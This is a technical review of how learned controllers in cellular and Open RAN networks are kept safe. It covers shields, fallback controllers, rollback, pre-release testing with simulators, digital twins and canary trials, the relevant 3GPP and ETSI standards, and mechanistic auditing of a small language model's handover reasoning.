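A stricter threshold does not help if the abstract model is wrong. Suppose a neighbouring cell sleeps 5 percent of the time, and tilting an antenna down opens a coverage hole only while that cell is asleep. The rule refers to coverage but not to the neighbour, so the abstract model omits the neighbour and records a 5 percent risk for the tilt change. The shield allows the change every time, even when the neighbour is asleep and the hole is certain. If the neighbour slept 15 percent of the time, the shield would always block the change, even though it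 is usually harmless.

The model checker cannot detect this error because it checks only the model, not the network. Nikou and colleagues left two related problems to future work: measuring how much accuracy the simplified model loses, and deriving safety guarantees from the degree of confidence in that model.

Software can at least detect that a model has started to predict badly. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a component that monitors a digital twin, which is a software model of the network. It compares each of the twin's predictions with the measured result and keeps a running average of the error. Averaging filters out noise but delays detection. For example, if each new error counts for a tenth of the average and the error jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, the average takes seven comparisons to pass 5.

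The rule itself can also be wrong. Nikou and colleagues describe one rule in English as "antenna never overshoots", meaning that the antenna's signal never reaches too far beyond its own area. In temporal logic this would be "always not overshooting", but the formula they print is "eventually not overshooting", which an antenna satisfies if it stops overshooting just once. A shield would enforce the formula as written, so someone who understands both the logic and the network has to check the formula against what the operator meant.

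Some rules leave no safe path. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou and Orlić, 2021) demonstrates an algorithm that calls for modifying or relaxing the rule in such cases. The longer paper explains that the algorithm's developers did this by trial and error. An operator that uses such a shield should record who relaxed a rule and why, or the shield may enforce a limit that nobody approved.

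### SafeSlice

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) combines a long-term limit with a check on every action. Every 100 milliseconds, its controller divides a base station's PRBs among three slices, for video, voice and virtual-reality games. It must use as little capacity as possible while keeping delay low for the gamers.

The long-term limit is part of the reward. For a slice with delay l, the controller earns

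1 / (1 + e^(c₁ × (l − c₂)))

where c₂ is the acceptable delay and c₁ sets how sharply the score falls around it. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 10 milliseconds, a delay of 8 scores 0.88, a delay of 10 scores 0.5 and a delay of 12 scores 0.12. The score starts to fall before the delay reaches the limit, which gives the controller a reason to keep its distance.

A second model, trained on simulated data, predicts the delay that a proposed allocation would cause. If the predicted delay exceeds the short-term limit for any slice, a safety layer replaces the allocation with the closest one predicted to stay within the limit.

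Nagib and colleagues trained the controllers with a delay limit of 10 milliseconds for gaming, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar traffic with limits of 10 and 5 milliseconds. They compared SafeSlice with a controller that had the same reward but no safety layer, and with one that used a Lagrangian penalty. SafeSlice reduced average delay by up to 83.23 percent, violations of the short-term limit by up to 93.24 percent and capacity use by up to 22.13 percent.

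These are the best results across several comparisons. The capacity saving must be relative to the Lagrangian controller, because the controller without a safety layer used the least capacity. The controller without a safety layer also failed to meet the long-term limit in every type of test, even though its reward included the limit. The Lagrangian controller did well on violations only in conditions similar to its training.

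A 93 percent reduction can still leave many violations. If a baseline broke the limit in 30 percent of periods, violations would still occur in about 2 percent of periods. The "instantaneous" limit applies to an average over all the users of a slice during 100 milliseconds. Three gamers with delays of 2, 2 and 20 milliseconds have an average delay of 8, so the slice meets a 10-millisecond limit even though one gamer's delay is twice that.

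The safety layer depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Their typical error was 4.42 milliseconds on a delay scale from 0 to 50, which is nearly as large as the stricter limit of 5. An allocation with a predicted delay of 4.9 milliseconds would pass, although the real delay could easily be 9. Nagib and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to prediction error is one reason SafeSlice did worse after they tightened the limit. They also report that a version with perfect predictions performed about the same overall, but they don't give the figure.

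The controller's input is another weak point. It consists of each slice's share of the traffic, without the total, so it stays the same if every slice's traffic doubles. The prediction model also receives the last measured delay, but this shows an overload only after it has begun. The published algorithm does not specify what to do when the model predicts that every possible allocation will break a limit, which is most likely to happen during an overload.

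All these tests ran in simulation. In real networks, the plan is for the controller to query the prediction model in the slower RIC over the A1 interface. That RIC cannot handle ten decisions a second, so the faster RIC would probably need its own copy of the model.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

Nobody can verify a learned controller completely, so runtime assurance lets it act only while the conditions for safe operation hold. The standard form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed for safety-critical machines. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts: a high-performance learned controller, a verified safe controller, a monitor, and a mechanism that switches between the two controllers.

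The switch has to happen while the fallback controller can still rescue the situation. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a version that switches when the monitor predicts that recovery will soon become impossible. For a limit on delay, the latest safe moment follows from

trigger ≤ limit − fastest rise × reaction time

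Suppose that a slice has a delay limit of 18 milliseconds, that delay can rise by 1 millisecond every 100 milliseconds, and that detection and switching together take 400 milliseconds. Delay can rise by 4 milliseconds before the fallback controller takes over, so the monitor must trigger at 14 milliseconds or lower. Slower reactions leave less room:

| Reaction time | Possible rise in delay | Highest safe trigger |
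|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 4 milliseconds | 14 milliseconds |
| 1 second | 10 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 7 seconds | 70 milliseconds | None |

A seven-second control loop is realistic for some systems. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents changed capacity quotas. Delivering a new quota to the base station software took a median of 265 milliseconds and at most 339. But the agents ran only once every five seconds, and collecting measurements took about another second, so the researchers estimated the whole loop at about seven seconds. A monitor running at that pace could not protect the 18-millisecond limit, whatever trigger it used.

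The reaction time has to include every source of delay. A measurement may be old when it reaches the monitor. A monitor that averages packet loss over ten seconds and triggers at 1.5 percent would take three seconds to notice a sudden jump from 0 to 5 percent. The data queue may also keep growing after the switch. If it grows for another 200 milliseconds in the example above, the trigger has to drop from 14 to 12.

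The calculation also assumes that the monitor receives correct data and that the designers know the fastest possible rise. A large crowd that starts filming at once could cause a faster rise than any on record. In a severe overload, no controller can meet every service commitment, and the fallback controller can only protect the most important services.

*OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) used a similar switch for a network-slicing controller that learned on a laboratory network with 4G and 5G radio equipment. The controller had a limit on its average cost over a period such as a day. At each step, the system added up the cost so far, the cost it expected if a rule-based controller ran the rest of the period, and a margin for uncertainty. If the sum reached the total allowed for the period, the rule-based controller took over until the period ended.

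For example, suppose the daily budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, and the expected further cost is 2 with a standard deviation of 1. With a margin of one standard deviation, the sum is 9, so the learned controller continues. If the margin is two standard deviations, the sum reaches the budget of 10 and the rules take over.

Liu and colleagues found that a learning controller with only a fixed penalty could violate the SLA more than 30 percent of the time. A system that combined the switch, an adjustable penalty and prior training to imitate the rules reduced violations to 0.06 percent during learning and used 61.3 percent less capacity than the rules alone. Because the switch protects a budget, the learned controller can still cause several violations before the switch removes it from control.

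Nagib and colleagues consider the rule-based controller in OnSlicing too slow for real-time use because it searched a grid of possible settings. Speed matters here because the reaction time includes the time a fallback controller needs to make its first decision.

### Newer tests on hardware

*SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) combines checks before and after each action. A model gives lower and upper estimates of how each candidate setting would affect throughput and delay. The system rejects a candidate if its pessimistic estimate breaks the SLA or if it conflicts with rules derived from past records. A language model chooses from the ranked candidates but cannot send unchecked commands to the network. If no candidate passes, the system keeps the current setting, which covers the case that SafeSlice leaves open.

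After a change, the system waits ten seconds and compares the new measurements with the old ones. It keeps the change only if the user who was having trouble is better off and the other slice performs no worse. Otherwise it restores the earlier setting.

The researchers tested SlicePlanner over a real radio link, with one software base station and two commercial 5G devices in separate slices. At every load level, its peak packet loss and peak jitter (variation in delay) were lower than those of a language model alone and of two controllers that relied on past records. SlicePlanner also did better than a version without the check after each action.

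The paper's abstract mentions the radio test and then reports up to 86 percent fewer delay violations than fixed slicing and 50 percent fewer than reinforcement learning. Those percentages match the results of a separate simulation with 26 users and three slices:

| Controller | Violations, broadband slice | Violations, low-delay slice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slicing | 38.2% | 41.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 13.4% |
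| SlicePlanner without rollback | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| SlicePlanner | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Rollback removed about 40 percent of the violations that remained after the checks before each action, without lowering average throughput. But a violation rate of 6.8 percent would be far too high for cranes, and the simulation included only one sudden rise in traffic.

Other recent designs have less evidence behind them. *FAROS* (2026), which adds forecasts and risk estimates to reinforcement learning for slicing, has yet to test its design in a closed loop with a simulated network. It also leaves open how to recalibrate the risk estimates when conditions change substantially. None of the tests described in this section ran on a commercial network.

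### Undoing a bad change

Rollback restores an earlier setting after a change has turned out badly. Sending the command can be fast. In SlicePlanner's radio test, the base station confirmed a new division of PRBs in less than a millisecond. The network is exposed to a bad setting mostly during the wait to see whether the change worked, which lasted ten seconds in that test and can last a day for antenna tilt.

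A shorter wait would expose users to a harmful change for less time but make mistakes more likely. If traffic falls during the ten seconds, a harmful change can look like an improvement, and a burst of traffic can make a good change look harmful. Running the old and new settings in similar cells at the same time would help separate the effect of the change from the effect of traffic, provided the cells do not interfere with each other.

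Returning to the earlier setting may not be safe either. SlicePlanner usually acts because a user already has a problem, so rollback returns that user to the setting in which the problem arose. The twin-fidelity design falls back to the action with the best measured result so far. That action may have done well only because traffic was light, so a fallback setting needs a record of the conditions in which it worked.

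Restoring a setting does not undo the harm it has already caused, such as a dropped emergency call or a crane that kept moving because it missed a stop command. Phones that switched to another cell may stay there after the antenna returns to its old angle, and other controllers may have changed their own settings in response. Only a check before the action can prevent these harms.

Designers can also restrict a controller to changes that are easy to reverse. In the energy-saving hardware testbed of *RAN-JEPA* (2026), one of four cells always stays on to provide coverage. The other three may sleep, but their radios do not shut down completely, and the system returns each cell to its active setting before that cell carries traffic again.

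Operators that combine software from several suppliers will have to arrange much of this themselves. Lu and colleagues found that common O-RAN conventions for rollback interfaces are not yet established in the research literature.

### What caution costs

Every safety margin reduces performance. If delay normally varies between 9 and 13 milliseconds, a trigger set at 12 will often switch to the fallback controller when nothing is wrong, leaving the learned controller off much of the time.

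In Kumar's simulation, the constrained controller used 73 percent more energy in normal traffic than the unconstrained one. Fixed thresholds had no violations and used only 27 percent more than the unconstrained controller. Comparing a safe controller with an unsafe one therefore overstates the energy needed for safety, and a simple rule that meets the same limits is a fairer benchmark.

An operator can also choose to accept some harm. In *ONDT* (2026), which tests control applications in a virtual copy of a network, a learned model decides when to switch off extra cells. A simple rule switches them back on if too many users fall below their required throughput. The system saved about 35 percent of energy on average, while the share of throughput outages rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. The rule reacts only after service becomes too slow, and it waits for stable measurements so that cells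 do not keep switching on and off. Switching cells back on earlier would protect more users but save less energy.

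## What can be tested before a controller goes live?

Shields, fallback controllers and rollback limit the harm a bad controller does on a live network. Tests before release should keep most bad controllers off the network. Suppose an operator wants to replace the fixed rules that tilt its antennas with a learned controller. Once a day, the controller decides whether each antenna should tilt further down, tilt up or stay where it is. A cautious release would have seven stages, and only the last two would affect customers.

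| Stage | What happens | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The controller's model makes predictions for records it did not train on | The consequences of its actions |
| Off-policy evaluation | Engineers estimate its results from the old controller's logs | Actions the old controller never took |
| Simulator or digital twin | It controls a software model of the network | Whatever the model leaves out |
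| Hardware testbed | It controls real equipment in a laboratory | The scale and variety of a real network |
| Shadow mode | It receives live data but controls nothing | The network's response to its decisions |
| Canary trial | It controls a few live cells | Rare failures and the effects of running everywhere |
| Wider release | It controls more cells, a group at a time | Conditions that have not occurred yet |

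### Held-out data

Engineers usually start by testing on records that they kept out of training. If the tilt controller contains a model that predicts tomorrow's coverage, they compare its predictions with the coverage that the network measured. This catches a model that has memorised its training data, provided the test records differ enough from the training records. If engineers split the days at random, the model may be trained on a Tuesday and tested on the Wednesday, when traffic was almost the same. Holding out whole sites and the most recent months gives a better idea of how the model will perform at new sites and in later months.

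However, a controller can perform badly even if its model has a low average error. The model may predict coverage well at the usual tilts but badly at others. A controller that maximizes predicted coverage will tend to pick settings whose benefits the model overestimates. The records are also fixed, whereas each tilt change on a live network affects the next measurements the controller receives.

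### Estimating results from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would have done, using logs from an old one. The most common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to the logged actions that the new policy would take more often:

estimated reward = average over the log of (new probability ÷ old probability) × reward

Suppose the old controller chose at random between two actions, and the log covers 100 days at one antenna under similar conditions:

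| Action | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Days in log | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the angle | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.6 |
| Tilt down | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 20 | 0.7 |

The estimate for the new controller is (80 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 20 × 3 × 0.7) ÷ 100 = 0.66. The old controller's average was 0.62, so the new one looks better, although nobody has run it yet. But most of the estimate comes from only 20 days. By a standard approximation, the estimate from these 100 weighted days is about as precise as one from 50 days of running the new controller itself.

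The problem grows when earlier decisions affect later ones, because the method must then weight whole sequences of actions, and the weights multiply. A run of ten downward tilts would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The old controller would almost never produce such a run, but if one appeared in the log, it would dominate the estimate.

Now suppose another candidate keeps the angle 40 percent of the time, tilts down 30 percent and tilts up 30 percent. The old controller never tilted up, so the log contains no examples of that action, and its weight, 0.3 ÷ 0, is undefined. The formula adds up the other two actions and returns 0.45. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the true value could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75, depending on what happens when the antenna tilts up. A popular variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of days and returns 0.64. This treats tilting up as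 working about as well as the other actions, even if it would leave a village without coverage.

Collecting more of the same logs doesn't help. Engineers can at least detect the problem by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1. Here it is 0.7 because there is no evidence for 30% of the decisions.

Off-policy evaluation is hardest when the old controller follows fixed rules, because it always takes the same action in the same situation and so provides no data on the alternatives. The operator may first have to add small random variations to the old controller's actions, within a safe region, and record the probability of each action along with its result.

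### How faithful are simulators and digital twins?

Testing the upward tilt in a simulator harms no one, but a controller that learns to do well there may do worse in the real network. Lu and colleagues call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. They describe three ways to narrow it: training on many varied versions of the simulator, tuning the simulator until it reproduces records from the real network, and adapting the controller to real data afterwards.

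In *MIRAGE*, Saeizadeh, Feraudo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a digital twin differed from a real 5G network on one floor of a university building. The network had one base station and two Samsung phones, one in plain view of the antenna and the other behind a conference room. The twin ran the same base station software, replaced the phones with software versions, and calculated the radio signals from a 3D model of the floor. The researchers then sent each phone 50 megabits per second.

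The twin's throughput was 1.45 percent too high for the phone in plain view and 36.5 percent too low for the phone behind the conference room. The close match for the first phone is weaker evidence of the twin's accuracy than it looks, because the real phone and its software copy each received nearly all the data sent to it. Their throughput would have matched even if one link could have carried far more than the other.

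The researchers next used the twin to make decisions. Each phone had its own slice, with throughput capped at 25 megabits per second for the phone in view and 10 for the other. A program lowered the slice's share of PRBs in the twin, five percentage points at a time, until the twin's throughput was within the limit. It then applied that share to the real network.

For the phone in view, the program tried 16 intermediate shares in the twin, and the first one it applied to the real network, 15 percent, worked. For the other phone, it changed the real network four times, to 65, 35, 25 and then 20 percent. The twin tended to underestimate this phone's throughput, so shares larger than the phone needed looked acceptable. If the original error of 36.5 percent still applied, 10 megabits per second in the twin would correspond to almost 16 on the real link.

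The direction of the twin's error matters as much as its size. A twin that underestimates throughput is dangerous when the rule sets a maximum, because it can approve settings that exceed the limit. When the rule guarantees a minimum, the same error only makes the twin reject some acceptable settings. In the experiment, only the twin's measurements could restart the search, so the program might have done nothing if the real slice had exceeded its limit while the twin stayed below it. Operators should avoid this weakness.

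*Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) also compares the radio emulator Colosseum with the Arena testbed, where signals travel through the air. Signal quality was similar for two of the three devices, but for the third it differed consistently by about 5 decibels, a factor of about three. The work attributes this mainly to uncontrolled interference in the real environment and to differences in power between simulated devices and real smartphones.

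Twins as detailed as MIRAGE are also hard to scale up. In tests by Saeizadeh and colleagues, a single twin of one cell met all the criteria for timing and data delivery in all five completed runs. When four such twins shared a powerful graphics processor, no run met all the criteria. The cells were independent, so these runs did not test interference between neighbouring cells, the effect that matters most for antenna tilt.

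An operator with 21 cells would probably use a simpler simulator. According to *MORPH* (2026), custom simulators often leave out retransmissions of lost data, the overhead of control messages and processing delays, so controllers trained on them generalise poorly.

Some studies of twins use no real network. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* generated both the "live" network and its twin from the same model, then gave the twin a wrong value for the neighbouring cells' transmit power. This is a sound way to test whether a monitor detects an error of known size, but it provides no evidence of how large the errors in real twins are.

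Even an accurate twin only predicts what an action would do. Belter and Głąbowski treat whether the network should allow the action under current conditions as a separate question. For example, if a twin predicts that a new antenna tilt will raise average throughput by 5 percent and lower coverage at the cell edge by 1 percent, someone must already have decided how much loss of coverage is acceptable.

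The criterion also has to allow for the twin's own error. If the maximum is 10 megabits per second and the twin reads 36.5 percent low, the operator should approve only settings for which the twin predicts 6.35 megabits per second or less. Even that margin might not be enough, because an error measured at one setting may not apply at another. For the phone in plain view, the twin and the real network agreed closely at first but diverged once the new PRB share took effect.

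### Searching for the worst case

A controller can do well in ordinary simulator tests, which use typical traffic, and still fail badly in some unusual situation. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a program that looks for such situations and then corrects the controller's behaviour in them.

Searching for the lowest score would mostly turn up outages in which every controller fails. REGUARD instead maximises regret:

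regret = score of the best reference controller − score of the learned controller

Regret is the best reference controller's score minus the learned controller's score in the same scenario, meaning the same sequence of network conditions. The references are established hand-written methods. If the learned controller scores 20 and the best reference scores 25, the regret is only 5, and the low score is due to bad conditions. If the learned controller scores 50 and the best reference scores 90, the regret is 40, and the learned controller has made an avoidable mistake. A reinforcement-learning program searches for scenarios with large regret, receiving a higher reward the larger the regret it finds. Operators can restrict the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping packet loss.

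Hè and colleagues tested three published controllers, none of which controls a radio network. Sage handles congestion control by setting how fast a computer sends data, Park assigns jobs to servers, and Pensieve sets the quality of streaming video.

| Controller | Average gap, normal conditions | Average gap, scenarios REGUARD found | Share of gap removed in first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
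| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% |
| Pensieve (logarithmic scale) | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a performance loss of 43 to 64 percent for all three controllers, but the detailed results give the gap as a percentage only for Sage and Park.

The failures had recognisable causes. In one scenario, Park sent 97.3 percent of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. When a link's capacity suddenly fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its sending window too far, from 261 packets to 11. It then took more than nine seconds to get back to half the earlier size, compared with 50 milliseconds for the reference method, BBR.

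To correct such mistakes, REGUARD compares what the learned controller and the successful reference did in each scenario and turns the differences into short rules. One rule for Pensieve keeps the video bitrate below 750 kilobits per second when little video is left in the buffer, recent throughput is low, recent delays are long and the next piece of video is large.

The corrections are limited. For Sage, a rule can raise or lower the controller's action by one fixed step, within the permitted range. For Park and Pensieve, a rule removes some options, and the remaining option that the controller ranks highest takes effect. When no rule applies, the controller's decision is unchanged.

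After three rounds of searching and correcting, Sage's average gap in newly found scenarios had fallen to 3.8 percent and Park's to 2.4 percent. The rules also slightly improved results in normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios could make those results worse.

REGUARD's theorem covers its search but not its corrections. It guarantees that the regret found is at least the true worst case minus two errors, one from an imperfect search and one from imperfect references. Hè and colleagues say that the theorem does not show that any particular search keeps its error small. A large regret therefore proves that there is a problem, but the controller may still be unsafe if the search finds only a small one.

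Applying the method to antenna tilt would require a radio simulator that can replay the same traffic and user movements under several controllers. The simulator's errors would carry over to the search, which could even select scenarios because of those errors and report failures that could not happen in a real network. The search would also miss scenarios in which every controller fails, because regret is zero if, for example, all of them would leave an emergency caller without coverage. An operator should therefore search separately for violations of its absolute limits.

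### Testbeds and shadow mode

A hardware testbed runs the controller with real base station software, and often with real radios and phones. It can reveal faults that a simulator's designers did not think to include, such as late measurements, commands that the base station rejects and software crashes. For example, an experiment on a running system revealed the seven-second control loop described earlier.

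Most testbeds are small. The MIRAGE testbed and the one that tested SlicePlanner each had two phones, so neither could show how a controller behaves when a train full of passengers moves from cell to cell. *MORPH* describes a choice between simulators that lack fidelity and testbeds that cover too few situations.

Shadow mode provides the scale that a testbed lacks. The tilt controller receives live data from every cell, and software records its decisions without carrying them out. Engineers can see whether the data arrive on time and in the right format, how often the controller disagrees with the old rules, and how many of its proposals a shield would have blocked. They can also investigate the oddest decisions before the controller goes live.

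However, the data always reflect the old controller's decisions. Suppose the learned controller would move an antenna from 6 degrees to 8 in half-degree steps. The antenna stays at 6, so the next day the controller receives data for 6 degrees and proposes the same step again. Twenty days in shadow mode would test that step twenty times and never reach the next one, so shadow mode would not reveal a problem that starts at 7.5 degrees.

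### The first live cells

In a canary trial, the new controller runs a few live cells while the old one runs the rest of the network. This is the first stage that shows how real users and phones respond to the new controller's decisions over time.

Small trials have trouble detecting small effects. Suppose that 0.5 percent of calls normally drop and the new controller raises this by a fifth, to 0.6 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level, the operator would need about 86,000 calls under each controller. Five cells with 1,000 calls a day each would take about 17 days to carry that many. The number of calls needed is actually higher because calls in the same cell on the same day tend to fail together. Harm to a small group, such as the users of one slice, takes even longer to detect.

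Before a trial, the operator should decide how long it will last and which results will end it early. The operator should also count dropped calls in neighbouring cells. The trial should include some difficult sites, because one limited to flat suburbs would reveal little about a hilly city centre.

If every cell in a canary trial has only neighbours running the old rules, the trial can't show what happens when neighbouring cells both run the new controller. Each may reduce its coverage while the other still covers the area between them, leaving that area without coverage. After a successful canary trial, operators should therefore test the controller on a cluster of adjacent cells and then on larger areas, with each step long enough to include both weekday and weekend traffic.

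In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) treat canary trials and rollback rules as gates that an agent built on a language model must not be able to bypass. They surveyed the evidence and found it comparatively strong for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change configurations or run a closed loop, which need these gates most.

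### What the standards require

ETSI's *TS 128 105* (2025) is version 19.3.0 of TS 28.105, 3GPP's specification for managing AI models. It defines how a customer of the management system, such as an operator, can request a test, set performance requirements, receive a report and ask for retraining if the model falls short. It requires systems that offer testing to support test requests and performance reports.

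The specification also provides for emulation, in which the model runs in an artificial environment before it reaches the production network. According to the specification, a model that skips this step may harm the network, because training conditions differ from real ones. *AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025), a set of slides for a 3GPP workshop, confirms that the step is nevertheless optional. The sequence in the slides is training, testing, emulation, deployment and use, with no separate stage for shadow mode or a canary trial. An operator could still run a canary trial, because the specification requires that each loaded copy of a model can be managed individually.

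For testing, ETSI lists accuracy, precision, recall, the F1 score and three measures of average error, but lets the customer set the required values. These indicators suit a model that predicts traffic, because its predictions can be compared with measured values. They suit the tilt controller less well, because no record shows which angle would have been correct. The list is open-ended, so an operator can add other indicators, such as coverage at the cell edge during emulation.

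An operator that sets no requirements may have little protection. The specification allows a management system to load a new model without a specific request. The operator can restrict this with a policy, for example by requiring a minimum test result or limiting loading to certain hours, but it has to choose the values.

The specification calls for reinforcement learning controllers to explore only within a controlled range of settings and to have fallback actions in case they behave unexpectedly. Controllers that learn from stored data may go through testing and emulation before deployment. Those that learn directly on the live network may skip both as separate steps, but this version of the specification does not yet support such controllers.

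3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0* places algorithms and models outside the organisation's scope, and base stations do not exchange information about how well their models perform.

The specification is still changing. In 2026 the contributor ruiyue updated its interface file from version 19.4.0 to 19.5.0 in 3GPP's code repository (*Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19*). Al-Kanani and Yao list reinforcement learning among the techniques whose management 3GPP plans to study for the next release. The outline of that study, 3GPP's *TR 28.882* (2025), has headings for testing and emulation.

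*xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) reports that O-RAN's specifications do not permit untrained xApps, and that every model must be trained and validated offline before it appears in the catalogue from which operators deploy. *AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*, a set of notes on the O-RAN workflow, adds that this applies even to reinforcement learning models, which can then continue to learn on the network. Neither source mentions a minimum score that a model must reach. Cinemre and colleagues also warn that two validated xApps may conflict under some conditions and coexist under others.

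## Can an auditor find out why a model made a decision?

Tests before release measure a controller's decisions or their effects on the network. A controller can pass these tests by relying on a coincidence in its training data instead of the correct rule, and then make wrong decisions once the coincidence no longer holds. To detect this reliance before it causes errors, an auditor needs evidence about how the controller reaches its decisions.

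### One answer, two possible rules

Handover is a good example because 3GPP has written down a condition for it. In LTE, the 4G standard, a phone reports an "A3 event" when a neighbouring cell becomes sufficiently stronger than the cell that serves it. As Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, explain it, the condition is

neighbour's signal + neighbour's offsets > serving cell's signal + hysteresis + event offset

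The neighbour's offsets let an operator favour particular cells or frequencies. Hysteresis is a margin that keeps a brief fluctuation from triggering a handover. Signal strength is measured in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), and values closer to zero mean a stronger signal.

If the neighbour's offsets are 0, the hysteresis is 1 decibel and the event offset is 2 decibels, the neighbour must be more than 3 decibels stronger than the serving cell, which is about twice the power. If phones in the training data also nearly always changed cells after the serving signal had dropped below −105 dBm, a model could learn to hand over below that level and ignore the neighbour.

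| Serving cell | Neighbour | Difference | A3 condition | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −110 dBm | −104 dBm | 6 dB | Hand over | Hand over |
| −95 dBm | −96 dBm | −1 dB | Stay | Stay |
| −108 dBm | −107 dBm | 1 dB | Stay | Hand over |
| −90 dBm | −84 dBm | 6 dB | Hand over | Stay |

If the test data contain only cases like the top two rows, both models get full marks. Cases like the bottom row become common once the operator installs a small cell near its users, because both signals are strong there. Engineers who suspect this shortcut can add such cases to the test, but they can't think of every shortcut a model might learn.

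### Searching the model for the rule

Jiang and colleagues propose "mechanistic auditing", which examines a language model's internal calculations. The model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. An auditor can't easily read these lists, because a single number often helps represent several concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that rewrites each list as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. These features tend to be easier to interpret than the original numbers. In the study, there were eight times as many features as numbers in the original list, and 32 of them were active at once. The audit then proceeds as follows:

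1. Engineers turn a 3GPP clause, such as the A3 condition, into a detector. This is a short program that returns true or false for any set of measurements.
2. They run the model on many scenarios and record how active each feature is. A statistical test picks out the features that are more active when the detector returns true.
3. They remove these features from the model's calculations and measure how far its accuracy falls.
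4. They repeat the test with the same number of random features from the same layer. They also check that removing the features for one concept mainly harms decisions about that concept.

The comparison with random features is essential because removing many features at once harms almost any model. To remove a feature, the researchers delete the part of the activations that lies along the feature's direction:

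h′ = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the list of activations and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

A model passes if every protocol concept relevant to its decisions has such features and removing those features has the expected effects. Under the proposal, a separate program called a verification agent runs these tests before deployment and keeps models that rely on shortcuts out of the network, no matter how accurate they are.

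### Checking each decision

Once a model is in use, the verification agent would also check its decisions one by one. When the A3 condition holds, there are three possible verdicts:

| A3 features | Decision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Hand over | Consistent with the rule |
| Inactive | Either | Shortcut |
| Active | Stay | Routing failure |

A "shortcut" here means that the model decided without using the features that represent the condition. In a "routing failure", the model registered the condition but did not act on it.

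The agent can work in two modes. In monitoring mode, it records the verdicts without delaying any decision and alerts the operator if shortcuts and routing failures exceed a set share of recent decisions. In gating mode, it holds each decision until the check is complete. If the check fails, the fixed 3GPP logic takes over as a fallback controller.

In an O-RAN network, the agent would run as an xApp beside the models it audits, and an rApp would maintain the detectors. The agent needs the models' activations, so an operator would have to get its suppliers to provide access to them.

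Jiang and colleagues give several reasons to trust the agent. Each verdict traces to a clause in a specification. Engineers can test the agent on models deliberately trained to use a shortcut. The agent also can't configure the network itself, so in their view it fails safely. If it raises a false alarm in gating mode, the network loses only the benefit of the learned decision.

An A3 event triggers a report from the phone, but the network does not have to act on it, and sometimes it shouldn't. If the neighbouring cell is full, for example, a good controller may keep the phone where it is. An audit based on the A3 condition alone would classify this as a routing failure, and gating could then send the phone to the full cell. The detectors would have to cover load as well as signal strength, or the audit would penalise the judgement that operators want from a learned controller.

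There could also be many false alarms. Suppose a network makes 100,000 handover decisions a day, the audit flags 1 percent of them, and 5 percent of the flagged decisions are wrong. The operator would get 1,000 flags a day, and 950 of them would be for correct decisions. Jiang and colleagues say that both rates still need to be measured on real traffic.

### The test on a signalling model

The researchers tried the pre-deployment tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, but did not test the checks on individual decisions. They built 5,000 questions from signalling logs recorded in LTE field tests. Some questions ask for a value, some ask for a comparison between measurements, and others require several steps of reasoning. They used 500 questions to adapt the model, 3,500 to train the autoencoder and 1,000 for testing. The adapted model answered 59.2 percent of the test questions correctly,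 up from 10 percent before adaptation.

They looked for 15 concepts, including bands of signal strength, the A3 event and the handover procedure, and found matching features for 12. The other three describe the deployment scenario, which does not determine the answer.

An auditor can learn little about how well a model performs from finding such features. In each of the eight language models the researchers compared, between 45 and 52 percent of the active features matched some concept, but two of the models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly.

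The removals provide stronger evidence:

| Features removed | Questions | Effect on accuracy | Effect of removing random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matching features in the last layer | All test questions | 59.2% to 4.2% | 59.2% to 46.8% |
| 58 handover features | Handover | 96% to 0% | Less than 2 points |
| 58 handover features | Others | Down 8.5 points | Less than 2 points |

The loss on handover questions was about 11 times the loss on the others. A second model, Gemma-2-2B, gave a ratio of about 10. The A3 features were less specific, with a ratio of about 5. Removing them caused a loss of 100 points on questions involving the event and 20.5 points on the rest.

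These results show that the model's handover answers depend on information in those 58 features, but that information may not be the handover rule. The researchers found features for the 12 concepts in the model's first layer, where it has done little computation. Their detectors used event flags and labels from the logs as well as signal values. A feature might become active because a question mentions a handover, even if the model hasn't compared any signals. An auditor could test this by keeping the wording fixed, raising the neighbour's signal from 2 to 4 decibels above the serving cell's, and checking whether the feature becomes active at 3 decibels.

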